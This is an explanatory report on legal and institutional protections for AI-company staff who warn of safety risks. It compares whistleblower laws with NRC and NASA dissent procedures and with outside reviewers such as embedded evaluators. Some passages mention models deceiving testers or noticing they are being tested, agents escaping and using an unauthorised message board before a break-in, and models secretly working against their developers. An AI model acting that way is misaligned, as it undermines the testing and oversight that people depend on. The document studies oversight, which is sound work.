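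As under SB 53, the claim would be weaker if the lead knew only that the testers had made too few attempts. The lead might compare the release to opening a bridge without a proper inspection, which most people would call dangerous even if the bridge later proved sound. But engineers know how often bad bridges fail, and the lead would need comparable evidence about AI models, such as earlier models with similar scores that proved dangerous once testers tried harder.

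The broadest warnings would be the least likely to qualify for protection. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. A court could easily find this danger too ill-defined, because the estimate covers many possible events over many years, although no consequence could be graver and a 10% chance is not negligible. Jacob Coxon's warnings about the race between companies would face the same objection, even though many well-informed people share his fear.

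Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened to an employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and told the government. Under a danger standard, the answer would depend largely on when the employee gave the warning. Early in the year, a general worry that agents might escape could have looked speculative. After OpenAI staff saw agents using an unauthorised message board in late May, a warning would have been much more specific. The employee would also have had to explain why a break-in at a software company would endanger public health or safety. The Senate bill might make that easier because it also covers dangers to national security.

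### New York and Illinois

New York already protects employees of private companies who report dangerous but legal practices. Under section 740 of its Labor Law, an employer may not retaliate against someone who discloses a practice that the person reasonably believes "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Until January 2022, the employee had to show an actual violation of law that also created such a danger. Now a reasonable belief in either a violation or a danger is enough, even if it is mistaken.

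The law covers former employees and individual contractors, and it applies whether or not the disclosure was part of the person's job. The second rule would especially help the evaluation lead because it rules out the "duty speech" argument. The lead could tell a supervisor or a public body, such as a regulator or a legislature. Before going to a public body, an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer and allow time for a correction, with exceptions that include an imminent and serious danger. In any case, the lead has already told the executives.

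Several AI companies have offices in New York, so two colleagues who report the same danger may have different rights depending on where they work. New York courts might well draw on Chambers, but they don't have to follow it.

New York and Illinois both protect warnings of danger without a violation, though Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of violations. The Illinois law, as quoted by LawAI, protects any employee with a good-faith belief that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety.

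### The United Kingdom

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and British law has protected some warnings of danger since the late 1990s. Section 43B of the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who discloses information that, in the worker's reasonable belief, tends to show that the health or safety of "any individual has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Breach of a legal obligation is a separate ground, so the danger need not involve a violation.

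The danger doesn't have to be substantial, and it only has to threaten one person. A researcher who feared that a chatbot would encourage a particular group of vulnerable users to harm themselves could rely on this section without estimating how many would die.

The statute requires that people are likely to be endangered, and "likely" is the difficult word. In *Kraus v Penson* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal read the same word, in the ground about legal obligations, as meaning more probable than not. Even if tribunals read it that way for safety too, a 1% chance of disaster might still qualify, because a person can be endangered without being hurt. Someone standing under a loose roof tile is in danger even if it probably won't fall today. The lead could therefore argue that release would probably expose people to a serious risk, without claiming that an attack was probable.

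British law protects workers, including agency staff and many contractors. They can get protection most easily by reporting to their employer or to an official regulator responsible for the subject. Under stricter conditions, the law also protects reports to others, including journalists. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in the circumstances. There is a further condition, which the worker can meet by having already told the employer. The lead might therefore have some protection for going to the press after executives rejected the warning, though a tribunal would consider how much confidential information the lead had revealed.

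### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU rules in listed areas, including product safety, public health and consumer protection. Article 5 defines breaches as acts or omissions that are unlawful or that "defeat the object or the purpose of the rules". According to the preamble, this second category includes conduct that does not appear unlawful in formal terms.

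Suppose a rule requires a company to test each model before release. The company tests an early, weaker version, knowing that it will release a stronger one under the same name. It could say that it had tested the model, but it would have defeated the purpose of the rule. An employee could report this even if a lawyer had found a way to defend it. However, the purpose clause applies only where there is a rule, so it doesn't cover a danger that no EU law in the listed areas deals with.

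The Directive covers an unusually wide group: employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed people, shareholders, board members, volunteers and the staff of contractors and suppliers, so an outside tester could qualify. Ganz and Koch note that recipients must acknowledge a report within 7 days and give feedback within 3 months. The Directive also protects people who go public if authorities don't act in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Member states can extend these protections, as Ireland has done for dangers to health and safety.

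### What the EU AI Act changed

Employees can now cite rules in the EU AI Act of 2024. Article 87, which took effect on 2 August 2026, applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act.

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from such models, including risks to public health and safety. Part of the evaluation lead's complaint is therefore a question of law. The lead could report that the tests fell below the state of the art, which would be a breach, without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

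The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, strengthens this argument. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. In its safety and security chapter, signatories promise to use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that they underestimate a model's capabilities or that the model deceives its testers. These are almost exactly the two problems the lead complained about. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

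A company can break the Code without breaching the Act, since it may comply in another way. But a lead who could show that the testers had ignored the Code's methods would have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. Experts may still disagree about what the state of the art is. That question is narrower than whether the model is safe, and an investigator can compare the company's tests with what other developers do.

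The Code also lists several possible signs of a healthy risk culture. One is that the company doesn't retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from its models, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The information doesn't have to reveal a breach. However, because the Code offers this only as an example of a healthy culture, it gives employees much weaker protection than a statute would.

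The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. The tool accepts reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act from people with a professional connection to a model provider. An employee with only a general fear about AI would therefore need to connect it to a duty in the Act, such as the duty to assess systemic risks. Employees can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Unlike the California Attorney General, the Commission has had the power since August 2026 to conduct its own evaluations of general-purpose models and to restrict them if necessary.

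An American employee could use the tool but might not get the Directive's protection. The Directive works through the national laws of member states, and someone dismissed in San Francisco would probably struggle to enforce those laws against a Californian employer. A colleague in Dublin or Paris who sent the same report would be in a much better position.

### The tests compared

| Law | Is a breach needed? | How grave must the harm be? | Who is protected? | Who may receive the report? |
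|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | No, but the employer must have failed to respond appropriately | A substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors and colleagues who can act |
| US federal employee law | No | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Federal employees and applicants | Anyone, unless a statute or secrecy order restricts disclosure |
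| New York Labor Law | No | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Current and former employees and individual contractors | A supervisor, or a public body, usually after notice to the employer |
| UK Employment Rights Act | No | Likely danger to the health or safety of any individual | Workers, including agency staff and many contractors | The employer or an official regulator; others, including the press, under stricter conditions |
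| EU Whistleblower Directive with the AI Act | Yes, or conduct that defeats a rule's purpose | No minimum | Anyone in a wide range of work-related roles, including suppliers' staff | Internal channels and authorities, including the AI Office; the public in limited cases |

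## How nuclear regulators and NASA handle technical dissent

A law against retaliation might save the evaluation lead's job, but it doesn't make the company check whether the tests were too weak. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, and NASA have procedures aimed at this second problem. Both let staff formally dispute a technical decision without accusing anyone of misconduct, and a more senior manager must respond.

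### The NRC's Differing Professional Opinion programme

A differing professional opinion is a formal objection to an established NRC position on a technical, legal or policy matter. Under a directive approved in July 2023 (NRC, 2023), almost any employee or contractor can file one, normally after trying to settle the matter informally. Staff who object to a draft use the non-concurrence process, and allegations of misconduct go to the agency's Inspector General.

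| Step | What happens | Target time |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The employee describes the NRC's position, the objection, its importance for safety and what could happen if the NRC ignores it | None |
| Screening | The programme manager checks that the dissent qualifies and may try to settle it informally | 10 business days, plus 10 for a settlement |
| Panel | Normally three experts review the dispute and write a report | 10 business days to appoint them, 75 to report |
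| Decision | A senior manager accepts or rejects the dissent in writing, with reasons | 30 business days |
| Appeal | The Executive Director for Operations, the agency's top staff official, or in some cases the commissioners reconsider it | 77 business days |
| Publication | Managers decide whether to release the case file, if the employee wants them to | 10 business days |

The dissenter can suggest people for the panel, and one of them should normally get a seat. Panel members should have no authority over the dissenter and, as far as possible, should not have helped to form the disputed position. Before starting, they and the dissenter agree on a written summary of the issues, so the panel can't easily answer a different question from the one the dissenter asked. Panel members should also ignore the dissenter's qualifications and possible motives.

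The decision is less independent, because it normally falls to the head of the office that produced the disputed document, who doesn't have to follow the panel's advice. The written reasons must be detailed enough for an independent reader to understand, which at least makes it awkward to reject a strong report without a good argument. Contractors can't appeal. The programme doesn't accept fully anonymous submissions, but dissenters can have a manager file on their behalf so that only the manager knows who they are.

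The NRC doesn't promise to suspend a disputed decision during the review, though managers can act at once if the dissent reveals an immediate danger. Dissenters must carry out work based on the final decision, even if they still think it is wrong.

In March 2026 the NRC announced that it aims to resolve a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21 business days, down from 135, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). It plans to do this by ranking each dissent by its importance for safety, checking whether it has already dealt with the same issue, and freeing reviewers from their other work. Panels previously had 75 business days to write their reports, so they would have to work very differently. Congress and the White House had pushed the agency to become more efficient. Mike King, the Executive Director for Operations, said the change would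 not make reviews less thorough. The NRC had tested the faster approach only twice, both times on objections to drafts, so it was too early to tell whether he was right.

### Michael Peck's dissent over Diablo Canyon

The programme's best-known case concerns Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on California's central coast. In 2011 its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), sent the NRC a new study of the local geology, including the recently discovered Shoreline fault. Michael Peck was then the NRC's senior resident inspector at the plant. He pointed out in his *Differing Professional Opinion* that, by PG&E's own calculations, three nearby faults could shake the ground much harder than the earthquake used to set the plant's design basis. He argued that the NRC's response was inconsistent with its regulations and the plant's operating licence.

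Peck had begun with the non-concurrence process in 2012. He filed his differing professional opinion on 19 July 2013, according to the local newspaper New Times. He wanted the plant shut down until PG&E could show that it complied with its licence. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, writes in *Diablo Canyon* that he complained that PG&E had not fully evaluated whether an earthquake on the Shoreline fault could damage vital equipment, and that some of its other evaluations used methods the NRC did not accept.

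Peck was partly reporting a violation, because he thought the plant was operating outside its licence. But he was also disputing his own agency's technical and legal judgment, and he didn't need to show that any colleague had behaved badly. According to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*, he noted no immediate or significant safety issue but was concerned that the plant's safety margins were eroding.

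The NRC's staff thought the plant could withstand the newly estimated shaking, because engineers had already analysed the plant for a larger earthquake on another fault, the Hosgri. Peck thought the licence required PG&E to use a more cautious calculation. The panel sided with the staff, and the Executive Director for Operations rejected Peck's appeal.

The NRC published its response on 10 September 2014, almost 14 months after Peck filed his dissent and about two weeks after the Associated Press revealed it. New Times' *Solid Ground* reported that PG&E released its own study within the hour, which also found the plant safe. NRC staff had rushed to get the case file online that morning because they expected a lot of public interest, according to emails the agency later released (NRC, 2014).

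Five days later, Peck (2014), in *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)*, wrote that the agency had "carefully considered" his recommendations. In Senate testimony that December, the Committee to Bridge the Gap (2014), a nuclear watchdog group, accused the NRC of letting the plant run in violation of its central earthquake requirements. Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC and Nuclear Power Safety in 2014* alleged that the NRC had responded to Peck's objections with harassment, intimidation and investigations that found no wrongdoing. Peck's remark doesn't disprove this, since an agency can review an argument fairly while some of its managers mistreat the person who raised it.

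Peck didn't get the shutdown he wanted, but independent colleagues studied his argument, two senior officials had to give reasons for rejecting it, and the public can read the file.

### What the NRC's evaluations found

NRC staff rarely use these procedures. King told Nuclear News that they file about ten times a year or fewer, counting both dissents and objections to drafts, although the agency makes thousands of decisions. Most disagreements are presumably settled in ordinary discussion, but some staff may be afraid to file.

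Dissenters sometimes win, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes two panels that agreed with them. One found that the NRC had improperly dismissed safety concerns at the Columbia Generating Station. The other found that the agency had cited the Cooper plant in Nebraska for violations in 2017 when the plant had broken no rule. The Cooper dissenter thought the agency had been too strict, so the programme doesn't only serve people who want more caution.

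It is harder to tell how often dissents change decisions. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, compared dissent channels across the federal government in *Stifling Dissent* and found few public success stories. In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, Harrison (2018) reported that interviewees largely agreed the agency should keep its procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal answer. That is a respectable reason to keep them, but someone who fears an accident also wants the danger addressed.

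Harrison's review also compared the NRC with other organisations, including the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer's procedure focused on compliance, while the review described the NRC's procedures as "necessarily broader than compliance". The review collected more than 400 concerns about the NRC's procedures from staff, managers and outsiders, and the agency's records confirmed the complaints about delay.

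The NRC (2014) surveyed the 12 people who had filed differing professional opinions and still worked at the agency. All nine who replied said that management had heard their views, and eight thought the panel had been sufficiently knowledgeable, independent, impartial, timely and thorough. The survey left out anyone who had quit, and those people might have been the least satisfied.

Staff who had objected to drafts were much less happy. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) described a survey of these staff by the NRC's Office of Enforcement. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews after objecting, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% thought they had missed a promotion. Only 32% said managers had fully considered their views before deciding. Some of these percentages may cover only the people who reported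 bad consequences, so they don't reliably show how often retaliation happens.

Fear of retaliation extended well beyond the few people who had filed. In a 2015 survey of all staff, only 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's 2000 *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* noted that reviews in 1987, 1989 and 1994 had also found fear of reprisal.

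The NRC then studied the issue in depth and released a redacted version of the results with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). The agency concluded that perceptions of reprisal might stop employees from raising concerns, but that the data did not conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive. It blacked out the answers of people who had filed dissents because there were so few of them that readers might identify them.

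Utility Dive reported, from an unredacted copy, that everyone who answered the 2016 survey of dissenters felt excluded from work activities and passed over for advancement. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which publicised the figures, warned that "everyone" could have been a single person. The programme has too few users to produce good statistics about how it treats them.

### What the Columbia investigators found

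NASA's procedure for handling technical dissent owes much to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. During launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day. When the shuttle returned to Earth sixteen days after launch, hot gas entered the damaged wing, and all seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that engineers had made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, for example from military satellites, to learn how bad the damage was. Managers turned down or did not pursue the requests, partly because nobody had established a mandatory need for the pictures. The engineers couldn't establish that need without the information they wanted from the pictures. The Board observed that the engineers had to prove the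 shuttle was unsafe, when NASA normally required proof that it was safe.

One of them, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email strongly protesting the decision. He showed it to colleagues but never sent it to the mission's managers, and later explained that he hadn't wanted to bypass the chain of command. Pictures might not have saved the crew, though the Board thought another shuttle might have been able to rescue them, at considerable risk.

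The Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. The same managers were responsible for the shuttle programme's schedule, budget and safety, and they were under pressure to meet a February 2004 deadline for the International Space Station. The Board recommended an independent technical authority with control over technical requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

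### NASA's formal dissent and technical authority

NASA now has a way for staff to dissent and a separate line of technical managers. It called a formal objection a Dissenting Opinion until 2020, when it changed the name to Formal Dissent. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines this as a substantive disagreement with a decision that a person judges "not in the best interests of NASA" and important enough for higher management to review. The dissenter doesn't have to allege a violation. Under NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, staff should read NASA's interests broadly to include safety and mission success.

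NASA doesn't want staff to use the procedure for every disagreement. Training slides in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* give "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" as an example of something that doesn't qualify. The objection needs a sound rationale, and the dissenter must specifically ask for a recorded decision. The two sides present the facts they agree on and their competing arguments to the next level of management. A dissenter who loses can appeal to higher levels, up to the Administrator, who runs the agency.

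NASA's technical authorities are a separate chain of managers for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical matters. They don't report to the managers who run a project. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that when people in the two chains disagree, the dispute goes up one level in both chains at once. A project manager therefore can't settle it by outranking the engineer. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a project must follow a technical authority's direction about requirements that authority has set, unless higher management overturns the direction.

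The separation isn't complete. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* states the principle that "an individual cannot grade his or her own work", but it lets some engineering authorities also manage systems engineering on the same project, subject to extra conditions, and sometimes requires the project manager to agree to their appointment. Funding has also been difficult. In 2018, 15 years after the accident, NASA managers approved a plan to work out the minimum that NASA should fund independently and where the gaps were (*Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo*).

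A well-documented dissent came in June 2006, shortly before NASA wrote the procedure into its 2007 project rules. At the final review before the shuttle Discovery's next flight, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declined to approve the launch because they worried that foam might come off another part of the fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the space station until a rescue, so he was risking the vehicle more than the people. Scolese and O'Connor accepted this and did not take the matter further. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

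The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since a risky launch usually succeeds. But the objection reached the person who could stop the launch, and he had to answer its substance. Rocha's objection in 2003 never got that far. Scolese and O'Connor, however, were among the agency's most senior officials, so the episode is weaker evidence of how a junior engineer would have fared.

### What an AI company could copy

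NASA is a closer match for an AI company than the NRC is. Peck's colleagues were reviewing another organization's reactor, and the NRC had no commercial interest in its operation. NASA builds and flies its own vehicles, much as an AI company builds and releases its own models, and managers at both are under pressure to launch on schedule.

Most of the NRC's procedure would be easy to copy. A company could accept a written dissent, appoint three experts who had not worked on the release, and let the dissenter propose one of them. It could promise written reasons and an appeal to the board. The evaluation lead and the panel might agree that the question is whether the testers gave the model enough attempts to justify concluding that it stays below the threshold. The panel could then run longer tests to find out. OpenAI's review of safety concerns, by contrast, can end once the right people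 have made an informed decision.

The old NRC timetable of 135 business days, or about six months, would be too slow, because a company might have released the model and its successor by then. The new target of two to four weeks is more realistic. A company could also agree to hold a release while a panel examined the most serious dissents. Delays would be expensive, and a stubborn employee could abuse the process, so someone independent of the release would first have to screen dissents by severity.

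A separate technical authority like NASA's could help the lead even more, because the executives in charge of the release would no longer decide whether the tests were adequate. The head of testing could have a protected budget, report to the board, and receive no bonus for launching on time. But many employees of AI companies own shares, so even an independent tester may profit from a successful release, a conflict that NASA's engineers don't have. Someone in the company could also still overrule the head of testing, just as Griffin could overrule his chief engineer.

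A technical authority also needs requirements to enforce. Diablo Canyon had a licence and a calculated design earthquake, so the panel could compare PG&E's new figures with them, even though Peck disagreed about which calculation applied. Nobody has settled how many attempts a model should get at a dangerous task. A company could let its technical authority set a minimum, say 50 attempts, and require executives to request a written exception to run fewer. Skipped attempts would then be easy to detect, but the dissent panel would still have to judge whether 50 was enough.

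Public accountability is much harder for a private company to reproduce. In September 2026 two senior members of Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, wrote to the NRC to ask for every staff dissent about its current overhaul of nuclear regulation, along with management's replies. The letter was published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), whose members help set the agency's budget. Anyone can also request NRC records under the Freedom of Information Act, although the agency can withhold some of them. A company could publish its dissents voluntarily, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, but it would be tempted to hold back the embarrassing ones.

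A company also cannot create its own external regulator. Peck worked for the agency that licensed PG&E's plant, so PG&E could not have dismissed him or closed his case. Because an American AI developer needs no comparable licence to release a model, an internal panel of the company's own employees might be the only body that ever examines the lead's argument.

Copying the NRC's procedure wouldn't remove the fear of using it. The NRC threatens to discipline anyone who retaliates, and federal law protects its staff, yet many of them were still afraid. An AI company would probably need to write its protections into employment contracts, because otherwise it could drop the procedure as soon as a panel agreed with a dissenter about an important release.

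## Who outside the company could receive a risk judgment

Almost everyone inside the company who could review the evaluation lead's concern works for it or sits on its board. In 2024 the signatories of the Right to Warn letter asked for a way to reach an independent organisation with relevant expertise, but didn't name one. Since then a non-profit has begun putting insiders' questions to outside experts, and Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators work inside their offices. Lawyers have also proposed a government office to receive warnings about AI.

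### Asking independent experts

Third Opinion is a free service for people at AI companies who have seen something worrying and aren't sure how worried they should be. AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched it in December 2024 and invited questions on anything from technical safety to lobbying (OAISIS, 2024). The evaluation lead, who believes a model passed only because the tests were weak, would not have to allege a violation. The employer's conduct only has to be potentially against the public interest, and AIWI's *Third Opinion* lists the adequacy of testing protocols as a topic.

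The process works like this:

1. The employee writes a question that contains no confidential information and nothing that could identify them or their employer.
2. They submit it from a private computer through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from. AIWI stores no email addresses, so they get a login code and have to check back for replies.
3. AIWI helps them refine the question, usually in an anonymous call, and works out with them which experts to ask.
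4. The experts see the question only after accepting confidentiality terms. AIWI passes on their answers and any follow-up questions.
5. The employee can stop there or ask AIWI for an introduction to a support organisation that can hear confidential details under legal privilege. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

AIWI illustrates this with Tom, an invented employee who wonders whether his company should publish its test results. He ends up asking what should determine whether a lab publishes such results, and researchers answer over three weeks. AIWI can try to get answers faster, but the lead might not have three weeks before the release.

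The ban on confidential information is a bigger limitation. The lead could ask how many attempts testers should give a model before concluding that it can't help someone make a pathogen. But the lead couldn't reveal how many attempts this model got, or show the output in which it seemed to notice that it was being tested. The experts could therefore describe good testing but not say whether this release was dangerous.

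Their answers could still be useful. If three specialists all recommended far more attempts than the testers had made, the lead could go back to the executives with a stronger argument. The answers might also help show a court that the lead's belief was reasonable, provided the lead had kept a copy. If the specialists thought the testing sounded normal, the lead might decide to drop the matter.

The service protects people by keeping them anonymous, which may not be enough for someone with an unusual job. AIWI doesn't guarantee anonymity. It tells users to imagine a knowledgeable colleague reading the question, and suggests running a language model on their own computer to disguise their writing style. *Launching Third Opinion* also warns that a court could force the organisation to hand over conversations it had not yet deleted.

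AIWI does not appear to have published how many people have used Third Opinion, but there are signs of demand for this kind of help. In AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, 16 of 30 selected cases of anonymous disclosure between March 2025 and February 2026 concerned AI safety. The Signals Network's *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots* reports that the number of people contacting another support group rose by 268% in 2025, though that group helps whistleblowers of all kinds.

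### Consulting a lawyer before reporting internally

AIWI recommends that anyone with a high-stakes concern consult an independent lawyer before raising it, even inside the company. One reason is that who an employee tells first can affect their rights. In the *Digital Realty* case, the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, doesn't protect whistleblowers from retaliation if they have told their employer but not the Securities and Exchange Commission. That law would rarely cover a warning about a dangerous model, and SB 53 protects some internal reports, but few engineers could work out on their own which rule applied to them.

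Another reason to consult an independent lawyer is that the company's lawyers work for the company. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department. An independent lawyer can also check confidentiality and equity agreements for terms that could be used against the insider, and explain how to document the problem in a legally protected way.

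This advice doesn't quite fit how people behave. In *Call on AI Companies*, a post for its transparency campaign, AIWI says it expects insiders to raise most risks internally first. Safety researchers also criticise tests as part of their ordinary work and can't call a lawyer every time. The lead could sensibly get advice when the executives reject the objection, before going to Compliance or anyone outside the company. According to AIWI, most insiders seek support far too late.

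The lead should be careful about trade secrets even with a lawyer. LawAI notes that the federal immunity for revealing trade secrets covers disclosures to attorneys, but only for suspected violations of law. If the lead thinks the release is lawful, it would be safer to begin with a general description and ask the lawyer what else to share.

A chatbot is a poor substitute for a lawyer. Several whistleblowers contacted The Signals Network because ChatGPT recommended it, and the organization's staff worried about how much these people had typed into ChatGPT. An OpenAI employee who sought advice this way would be entering the concern into their employer's product.

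### Evaluators working inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access to some of its internal systems. They can see much of the confidential evidence that Third Opinion's experts can't.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the non-profit that had reviewed its Risk Reports. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, though it can require METR to redact certain sensitive information.

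Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind a published risk judgment. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know what METR concluded but can't check most of the reasoning.

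In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms were narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce, a non-profit, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access was not comparable to an employee's.

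Apollo Research is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. METR is searching for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire studies what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

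The published terms are clearest for three of these arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like access for a team of six | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems for four months | A handful of models and selected alignment tests for six weeks |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
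| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions, and METR can disclose them | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, but a board committee gets the full report |
| Can staff bring concerns freely? | Unclear | No, unless OpenAI has already approved them | Not mentioned in the published terms |

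Apollo and OpenAI were already arguing about access in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety research group, said the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). It is too early to tell who is right.

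### Whether staff can bring concerns to the evaluators

At OpenAI, most employees can't take a concern to Apollo privately. OpenAI has a list of employees it has approved in advance to speak with Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but an evaluation lead who isn't on it still couldn't have a substantive conversation with Apollo without the company knowing.

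Even an approved employee may struggle to get a concern published. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule reasonably stops evaluators from publishing rumours, but somebody presumably has to tell OpenAI what a claim is before it can attest to it. If only a few people knew enough to make the claim, OpenAI might work out who did. Apollo could establish the lead's complaint independently fairly easily if it had access to the test records, which should show how many attempts the model got.

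Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. She thought interviews were important because employees can point out what evaluators have missed. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Transluce might be particularly useful to the lead because it is judging how good OpenAI's tests are, which is close to the lead's complaint. However, it covers only alignment tests, not tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's reporting policy gives staff no direct route to that committee, so a weakness that Transluce confirmed could reach the directors even if Compliance had closed the lead's case.

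It is unclear whether Anthropic's staff can approach METR without telling a manager. Employee-like access probably lets METR talk to many of them, but it doesn't necessarily mean that staff may start those conversations themselves. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* envisions evaluators with access to staff as well as systems and documents, and recommends clear ways to escalate their findings.

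The law gives these conversations little protection. SB 53 doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so a California employee would depend mainly on the company's permission. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including its contact for METR, in a dispute over sensitive information, so staff would be wise to get that permission in writing. Companies could easily fix this by promising that any employee may discuss safety with an embedded evaluator without notifying anyone, and that the evaluator won't reveal the employee's identity. This would put few additional secrets at risk, since the companies chose these evaluators to examine confidential material.

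An evaluator who agreed with the lead still couldn't stop the release. Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its government supervisors. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, but it has published several criticisms of Anthropic's risk assessments, so the lack of authority seems the more serious problem.

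Publication may also come too late. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings come out, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That delay is sensible for a security flaw, but it wouldn't help someone worried about a release next week.

### A government office

A government office could have the authority that evaluators lack. LawAI recommends that any federal law protecting AI whistleblowers create a hotline or designate an office to receive their reports. Federal laws on railway and road safety already direct agencies to set up a process for reporting security problems. Bullock and Arnold made a similar recommendation to California in April 2025. They warned that without such an office, it might be unclear who was responsible for assessing a warning, sharing it securely with decision-makers or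 acting on it.

The office would accept judgments about danger. LawAI proposes protecting anyone who believes in good faith that they are reporting a "substantial and specific" potential danger to public health, public safety or national security. Its example is a model that users can easily trick into giving expert help with conventional explosives and terrorist attacks. SB 53's catastrophic risk clause might not protect a safety researcher who reported this danger, because the law's list of weapons doesn't include conventional explosives. LawAI's proposal would also protect contractors and independent testers, including unpaid ones.

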